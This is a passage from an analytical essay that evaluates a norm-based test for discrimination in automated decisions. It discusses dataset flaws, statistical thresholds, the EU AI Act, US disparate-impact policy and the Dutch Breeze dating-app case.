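Women's share of high incomes is well under 0.8 times men's, so the program reported a violation. It reported others for Black people and Nicaraguans, who also rarely had high incomes, and for married people, who too rarely had low ones. (The men and women add up to 32,561, although the paper gives the size of the dataset as 48,842, so the authors probably used only part of it.)

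On the German data, the test found one violation: foreign workers were too rarely classed as good risks. On COMPAS, it found that African Americans too rarely got low risk scores.

All the violations they report are indirect. Explicit violations were impossible because the authors had kept the protected attributes out of the imagined system's inputs in each case. The results therefore show that the program can compare rates, but they give little evidence of whether it can find proxies.

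### Whose decisions did the test check?

The paper defines each row of the decision record as a decision made by a machine-learning system. Only the COMPAS data fit this definition. The incomes in Adult come from the March 1994 Current Population Survey, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains, and the label in the German data records whether a borrower paid every instalment on time. Adult shows women earning less because they did earn less, not because a program classified them as low earners.

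The Adult result is thus a finding about the American labour market. It is a good reason to worry about a program trained on these data, but the program might widen or narrow the gap, and only testing its output would show which.

The German result has a worse problem, because it almost certainly identifies the wrong group. Criado and colleagues used the popular version of the data. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, that version has the codes for "foreign worker" reversed, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany appear to be German. A corrected version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), came with a warning about "severe errors" in the old coding.

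In *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022), a model rated 69% of those coded as foreign workers good, against 89% of the others. The ratio is 0.78, just under the threshold, but the codes are reversed, so the foreign workers did better. The paper also treats the gap as possible discrimination against foreigners, so the mistake is easy to make. Someone who had worked at the bank might have spotted it sooner than a statistician.

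Even with correct codes, the data could not show whether the bank unfairly turned foreigners away, since they cover only people who got a loan. They also cannot show whether the bank treated women fairly, because one code in the combined column for sex and marital status covers both women who are or have been married and single men. Criado and colleagues sensibly left that column as it was, but finding no discrimination in it is not evidence of equal treatment.

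For COMPAS, the authors write that their result coincides with the news organisation ProPublica's well-known finding of racial bias. Both point in the same direction, but ProPublica's complaint was about unequal error rates, while the norm compares how often each group gets a low score, whether or not the scores are right. An appendix defines a norm for errors. Among people with the same true outcome, it requires the system to be right about each group at least x times as often as about the best-served group. The authors don't report running it.

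The cruder comparison has some merit. Checking errors requires knowing who reoffended, but the COMPAS data record only new arrests, which depend on where the police patrol. The cruder comparison may also suit the intended users. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) cites a survey by Saha and colleagues in which non-experts found "equalized odds", a measure based on error rates, hard to understand.

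### Being spared a bad outcome also counts

The indirect norm applies to every outcome, good or bad, which has an odd result that the papers don't discuss. In the Adult dataset, 69.4% of men and 89.1% of women have low incomes, a ratio of 0.78. The program therefore flags men for having low incomes too rarely, based on the same data that lead it to flag women for having high incomes too rarely. It has no information that a low income is a disadvantage. A lay reader who sees both results in a report could reasonably conclude that the data are unfair to both men and women.

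Still, dropping the bad outcomes would be a mistake. If a bank approves 95% of men and 90% of women, the ratio for approvals is 0.95 and nothing looks wrong. But the bank refuses women twice as often as men (10% compared with 5%), and only the norm on refusals detects this. The program reports this as men being refused too rarely. A better version would ask the user which outcomes people want and word the violation accordingly.

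### When open use of gender passes as trivial

The label "inconsequential" is riskier. Criado and colleagues apply it when a system uses a protected attribute but no group falls below the threshold, on the grounds that the attribute is then "not affecting significantly the decision-making process". That doesn't follow. Consider a university whose program takes gender as an input:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
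|---|---|---|
| Department A | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Department B | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Total | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 |

If the applicants are otherwise alike, gender doubles or halves each applicant's chances. But the totals are equal, so the program finds no indirect violation and classifies the use of gender as inconsequential. A woman whom department A rejected because of her gender has still suffered direct discrimination, even though department B favours women.

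The program can also make the opposite error. If a system takes gender as an input but gives it no weight, and a gap in admissions comes from something else, the program would still classify the use of gender as consequential, because it never checks what caused the gap.

The appendix on compound discrimination offers a partial fix. It extends the indirect norm to combinations of protected attributes, so a user could check Black women separately. A user who listed "department" as a protected attribute could detect the unequal treatment of women in A and men in B, but would have to suspect the problem already. The paper does say that inconsequential violations deserve attention as possible signs of bad practice, and the report lists them, though a less reassuring name than "inconsequential" would help.

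### Who may grant an exception?

A system's result depends heavily on the permissions, and the person who enters them may work for the organisation that wants to use the system. Criado and colleagues give the example of salary in credit scoring. Salary correlates with gender because of the pay gap, but they treat its use as lawful because the lender wants to know whether people can repay and isn't trying to exclude women.

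A court would require the practice to be proportionate as well as to have a sensible purpose. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023), in *Equality, artificial intelligence, algorithms and automated decisions*, applies this test from the EU's Racial Equality Directive to a company whose varying prices hurt one ethnic group. A judge would probably accept profit as a legitimate aim. Whether the pricing is proportionate, and therefore legal, depends on such things as whether the company sells groceries or caviar, and whether the difference is 3 cents or 300 euros.

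For salary, too, the aim is easier to justify than the proportionality. Proportionality might depend on how much weight the lender gives to salary, and on whether payment history would predict repayment as well with less harm to women. A permission in the program records none of this. It is either on or off, so if an employer permits a small pay gap because of experience, the norm stays off even when the gap doubles. The program also accepts a permission to use race just as it accepts one to use salary, although the law rarely allows the use of race.

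The test does have one good safeguard, which is that permitting salary as a proxy for gender doesn't also permit unequal results. If the lender rated women as low-risk less than 80% as often as men, the disparity would still appear in the report unless the lender entered a second permission.

Criado and colleagues answer worries about exceptions by having the report list them all, along with the ratio, so that readers can see under which assumptions a system counts as free of discrimination. This seems to be the method's best feature. An auditor who disagrees with a permission can delete it and run the test again. The program does the counting, but a person is still responsible for the justification. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, examine the gap between European law and technical ideas of fairness, and Criado and colleagues at least don't claim that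 their test closes it.

But the formal permission doesn't include the reason for it, which may be wrong. For the German data, Criado and colleagues permitted differences by age because people supposedly become less likely to repay as they get older. In *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes*, a model trained on these data rated the youngest borrowers worst. It classed 68% of those up to about 37 as good risks, compared with 75% of those up to about 56 and 72% of the oldest group. If the designers of the test could permit a difference because of a belief that their own example data contradict, a hurried official surely could too. Requiring a written reason and some evidence with each permission would be an easy improvement.

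### Can non-experts use it?

The authors argue for norms because they are easier for lay people to understand, but left user studies that could confirm this to future work. No such studies seem to have followed. The DADD project, the research programme behind the test, lists only the 2020 and 2021 papers under this topic. The project surveyed 663 people for *Intersectional experiences of unfair treatment caused by automated computational systems*, but asked about their experiences of unfair treatment rather than the test.

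Studies of other tools give a rough idea of what to expect. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022), 388 people used a prototype to judge a loan system, but most had some background in programming, AI or statistics. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied people closer to those Criado and colleagues had in mind. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, they gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard with four fairness measures, including a ratio with the familiar 0.8 threshold.

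Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. Their median score on a test of understanding rose only from 40% before using the dashboard to 43% after. Participants who were already familiar with fairness measures felt more confident but understood little more, and the human resources staff did no better than the job seekers.

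Norms might well improve on this. A violation specifies both the group and the outcome, so users don't have to work out that "gender" means women or weigh up four measures. But users of Criado and colleagues' test also have to decide which gaps are justified. Verheyden and colleagues suspect that justifying a choice depends more on real understanding than spotting the worst-off group does, which their participants could often do without it.

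## The research agenda and what it asks of regulators

A program's user may not know enough to decide which gaps are justified. Criado and Such's 2019 chapter leaves four issues unresolved: society and culture, law and ethics, formal norms, and automated certification. In *Bias and Discrimination in AI*, they and their colleagues argue that computer science, law and sociology have each failed to solve the problem of digital discrimination alone.

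Discovering and Attesting Digital Discrimination (DADD), the project behind Criado and colleagues' norm-based test, ran from August 2018 to May 2022. Jose Such led it, and Criado was one of six co-investigators. The project made much more progress on some of the four issues than on others.

### Society and culture

What people treat as discrimination depends on where they live. Ferrer and colleagues cite older research in which skin colour mattered more in the United States than in Hong Kong, while language was an important marker in Belgium, Wales and France. A list of protected attributes from one country may therefore miss the main division in another, and a program can't determine from its data which attributes belong on it.

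Disadvantages also combine, which sociologists call intersectionality. Two genders, five ethnic groups and six age bands make 60 combinations. A dataset of 1,000 borrowers would have an average of about 17 people in each, too few for most statistical tests, so somebody has to know which combinations matter.

Small gaps can also grow. Mezei and Träger, in *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU*, describe a model by Baek and Makhdoumi in which two groups start with equal skills, but employers hire slightly fewer people from one of them. That group then has fewer chances to show its ability, so employers underestimate it further and eventually shut it out of most jobs. A test of the first year's decisions might find the gap too small to report, even though it would be easiest to correct at that stage.

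DADD's main work on culture studied language. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Caliskan and colleagues had shown that embeddings pick up human stereotypes, such as a link between women's names and family rather than careers. But they tested words that psychologists had already chosen, which could miss the slang and particular prejudices of an online community.

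In *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit*, which the DADD project lists among its papers, Ferrer, van Nuenen, Such and Criado let the data supply the words. They trained embeddings on comments from communities on Reddit, a discussion site. They then averaged the numbers for words that denote each of two groups, such as "she" and "woman" for women, and scored the evaluative words in the community's vocabulary:

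bias(word) = similarity(word, women) − similarity(word, men)

A word with a similarity of 0.5 to words for women and 0.2 to words for men scores 0.3, which counts as a bias towards women. Finally, the method sorts the most biased words by meaning. On text from Google News, it recovered biases that earlier researchers had reported. On Reddit, it found gender, religious and ethnic biases in different communities.

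These scores measure association, which isn't always prejudice. In a forum where women discuss harassment at work, "harassed" might be close to "women". Caliskan and colleagues' embeddings also predicted the share of women in 50 occupations, so some associations reflect facts. The Reddit study also doesn't connect a community's language to any automated decision. Ferrer and colleagues asked in 2019 whether embeddings contain the associations behind the arrest-record ads that Sweeney found, and that question remains open.

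The project's survey of 663 people came closer to real decisions by asking which systems had treated them unfairly and what they had done about it. Van Nuenen, Such and Coté recruited extra participants from groups at risk of discrimination. Participants described systems that reduced them to a fixed category or excluded them because of one attribute, and some had come to expect harm. Because of how the researchers chose the sample, the survey can't show how common such treatment is in the general population. It also misses discrimination that people couldn't notice, such as not being shown a job advertisement.

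### Law, ethics and transparency

One of the open challenges in *Bias and Discrimination in AI* is deciding how much bias is too much. The EU has no strict threshold for presuming discrimination. American courts have used the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates, and the Castaneda rule, under which the number of people selected from a group is suspicious if it is more than three standard deviations below what random selection would produce.

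These rules can disagree. Suppose two employers hire from a very large pool that is half women:

| People hired | Women hired | Women's rate ÷ men's rate | Standard deviations below expected | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 0.56 | 2.8 | Four-fifths |
| 10,000 | 4,800 | 0.92 | 4.0 | Castaneda |

The four-fifths rule measures the size of a gap, whereas the Castaneda rule measures how unlikely a gap that large would be by chance. As with conflicting fairness measures, statistics alone can't settle which rule to use.

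Law also doesn't settle every ethical question. The survey borrows a three-level scheme from the philosopher John Tasioulas, another DADD co-investigator. The levels are law, a society's shared morality, and the judgement of individuals and associations, which might write their own codes of practice. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues admit it isn't clear how to put these levels into practice in a technical system.

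*Transparency for whom?* (2020), by van Nuenen, Ferrer, Such and Coté, examines what transparency means for technical experts, legislators and the public, whose needs can differ a lot. An engineer might want the source code, while a rejected applicant wants to know the reason for one decision. The paper helps clarify what to disclose to whom, but disclosure doesn't determine which differences in treatment are acceptable. No paper on DADD's list is devoted to a legal threshold or a procedure for approving exceptions, so legal and ethical frameworks seem to have received much less attention than language or norms.

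### Norms and certification

DADD made the most concrete progress on formal norms, with the test that checks a record of past decisions. The survey also describes a more ambitious goal, "discrimination-aware AI", which would contain non-discrimination norms, detect when something it had learned was leading to discriminatory decisions, and alert a human expert or correct itself. The test doesn't do this, and a system that did would still need people to decide which norms and exceptions to give it.

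Certification got little attention. A certificate normally means that a system has passed, whereas the test's report lists violations and assumptions for the reader to judge. Criado and colleagues left even the interfaces for entering exceptions to future work. The published version of *Bias and Discrimination in AI* criticises methods that certify data and algorithms as free of bias, because they ignore social and ethical complexity and don't separate bias from discrimination. These problems are a good reason to doubt whether automated certification, in the ordinary sense, could work.

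### What Criado and Such say about regulation

The papers contain few direct recommendations to regulators. The survey's main legal conclusion, which follows the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, is that current laws are "badly equipped" to address algorithmic discrimination. The survey also raises two doubts about relying on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, for explanations of automated decisions. Such explanations often depend on someone being able to inspect the system, and they may not reveal whether it discriminates.

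Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues want the public to receive explanations and to understand AI better. Neither they nor Criado and colleagues, in the papers on norms, propose compulsory certification or a new regulator, so treating the test as a plan for regulation goes beyond what these papers propose.

Access has become somewhat easier since then. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened people's rights to an explanation of credit scores in 2023 and 2025, even where companies claim trade secrecy. But Mezei and Träger describe a possible "enforcement choke point", because people who suspect indirect discrimination can't get the training data or model details they need to prove it.

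They give the example of the Apple Card, a credit card Apple launched with Goldman Sachs in 2019. Some couples who shared their finances reported that the woman received a much lower credit limit. New York's financial regulator examined the bank's data and reported in 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination. The couples could not have settled the question themselves, which suggests that a regulator's power to demand records may matter more than an individual's right to an explanation.

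### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to look for bias before anyone complains. It classifies many systems in areas such as recruitment, education and public services as high-risk. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that developers must train, validate and test these systems on representative data. They must also examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes a recital that singles out feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, much as in Baek and Makhdoumi's model of hiring.

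But the Act doesn't settle how much bias is too much. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) highlights two open questions for developers: which biases make a model discriminatory, and what evidence would show that they have tried hard enough to find and correct them.

The Act helps with one obstacle to Criado and Such's test, the need for a record of people's protected attributes. Developers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if doing so is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if they protect people's rights.

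The developer of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. This is the closest thing in the Act to the certification on Criado and Such's list. For recruitment and credit scoring, the developer carries out the assessment without an outside body, so a company could judge its own exceptions. Public bodies and some private users, including lenders, must separately assess a system's effect on fundamental rights.

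Under the 2024 text, the duties for these uses would begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. *The Gender Code* (2025) views the Act's approach to gender favourably, but notes that its effectiveness has yet to be evaluated.

### Disparate impact in the United States

American federal policy has moved away from enforcing rules against indirect discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority. The EEOC then told staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil-rights rules for organisations that receive federal money. The planned withdrawal of the four-fifths guidelines is part of the same shift.

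Disparate impact remains unlawful in employment despite these changes. Congress wrote the prohibition into Title VII in 1991, and workers can sue without the EEOC's support. A separate law covers age, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that applicants aged 40 and over could bring a collective claim that Workday's screening software disadvantaged them. American employers therefore still have a reason to check their systems for indirect discrimination, though federal agencies are less likely to make them do it.

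### The Breeze case

The Dutch dating app Breeze illustrates how hard it can be to act on a suspected bias. It has about 30,000 active users a month and shows each only a handful of profiles a day, so its matching program strongly influences whom they can date. The program uses profile texts and records of whom people have liked. It has no access to photographs, and Breeze doesn't ask for users' ethnicity.

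Some users told the dating app Breeze that they weren't seeing enough ethnic diversity. The company asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which issues advisory decisions, whether it could change the program in response. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes the Institute's 2023 decision as one of the first in Europe to apply non-discrimination law to an algorithm.

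The suspected bias came from users' preferences. Most Breeze users are light-skinned, and research on online dating suggests that people tend to prefer partners of their own ethnicity. If the program favours profiles that other users have liked, it will show dark-skinned people less often. The same thing would happen on a rental site that ranked listings by past bookings.

The Institute found no direct discrimination because the program did not use ethnicity. Criado and Such might have called the case implicit direct discrimination if the texts and likes together revealed ethnicity. The Institute accepted Breeze's assumptions and found indirect discrimination. Because Breeze had offered no justification, the Institute decided that Breeze had to remove the effect. Doing so would not count as positive discrimination, since it would give dark-skinned users a more equal position, not a privileged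 one.

De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that confirming the bias would take a statistical analysis. Even if the bias exists, Breeze might be able to justify it. Helping people find dates is plausibly a legitimate aim, so the hardest question would be whether another program could do this equally well with less harm to dark-skinned users.

The Institute also held that users may have ethnic preferences but that Breeze may not amplify them. It is unclear whether an app may reproduce preferences without amplifying them. Suppose that 20% of viewers like the average light-skinned person's profile and 16% like the average dark-skinned person's. The figures below show dark-skinned users' results as a share of light-skinned users':

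| How often the app shows a profile | Views | Likes received |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| In proportion to its popularity | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| In proportion to its popularity squared | 0.64 | 0.51 |

An app that shows profiles in proportion to their popularity amplifies its users' preferences, even though this looks neutral and satisfies a fairness measure called equity. A 20% shortfall in likes per view becomes a 36% shortfall in total likes.

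Equal views would avoid this, though users might wait longer for a match. Equal views can also be the wrong target if people in one group find partners sooner and stop using the app. Comparing only equally active users would account for that, but some users may have become inactive because the app rarely showed them to anyone.

Breeze can't easily measure any of this. The GDPR generally prohibits recording ethnicity without explicit consent, and the users who consent may not be typical. The AI Act's exception for correcting bias doesn't help because dating apps aren't high-risk systems, although the Commission's 2025 proposal would extend the exception to other systems. In the meantime, Breeze could reduce the advantage of popular profiles in general or guarantee every active user a minimum number of views. It has started letting users choose where to meet, which may help some Muslims who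 want to avoid bars.

A month later the Institute heard the case of a dark-skinned student who alleged that exam-monitoring software had failed to recognise her face properly. The university's evidence was decisive, as it proved that the software had not disadvantaged her compared with light-skinned students. In 2025 the Institute found that Facebook had discriminated indirectly against women, after research showed that it displayed advertisements for jobs such as mechanic mainly to men.

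### Can a computer certify equality?

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell object that European equality law depends too much on context to automate. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a gap between them must be to count as discrimination, often with little use of statistics.

The *Seymour-Smith* litigation illustrates the difficulty. It concerned a British rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The women's rate was 0.89 of the men's, so access to the claim would pass the four-fifths rule. In 1999 the European Court of Justice thought that the difference did not, on its face, look large enough. The House of Lords nevertheless decided in 2000 that it was large enough because it had persisted for years, but held that the government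 had justified the rule. Criado and Such's program could not have made those judgements under any setting.

Criado and Such accept much of this objection. The survey concludes that encoding the legal, social and ethical context would not be enough to determine how much bias is too much. Wachter and colleagues do recommend measurement, using a standard statistic that compares groups after accounting for a relevant factor, but they would leave judges to interpret it. Their proposal is fairly similar to a report that lists its exceptions for others to challenge.

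A certificate that a system does not discriminate seems unrealistic, because a court might reject an exception that the certificate depends on. A computer could certify narrower facts, such as that a system doesn't take gender as an input, or that women's selection rate was 85% of men's in last year's records. To be useful, the certificate would have to name the person who approved each exception and expire when the system or the population changed. Breeze could not get even a reliable certificate of its selection rates by ethnicity, because it has no complete record of its users' ethnicity.
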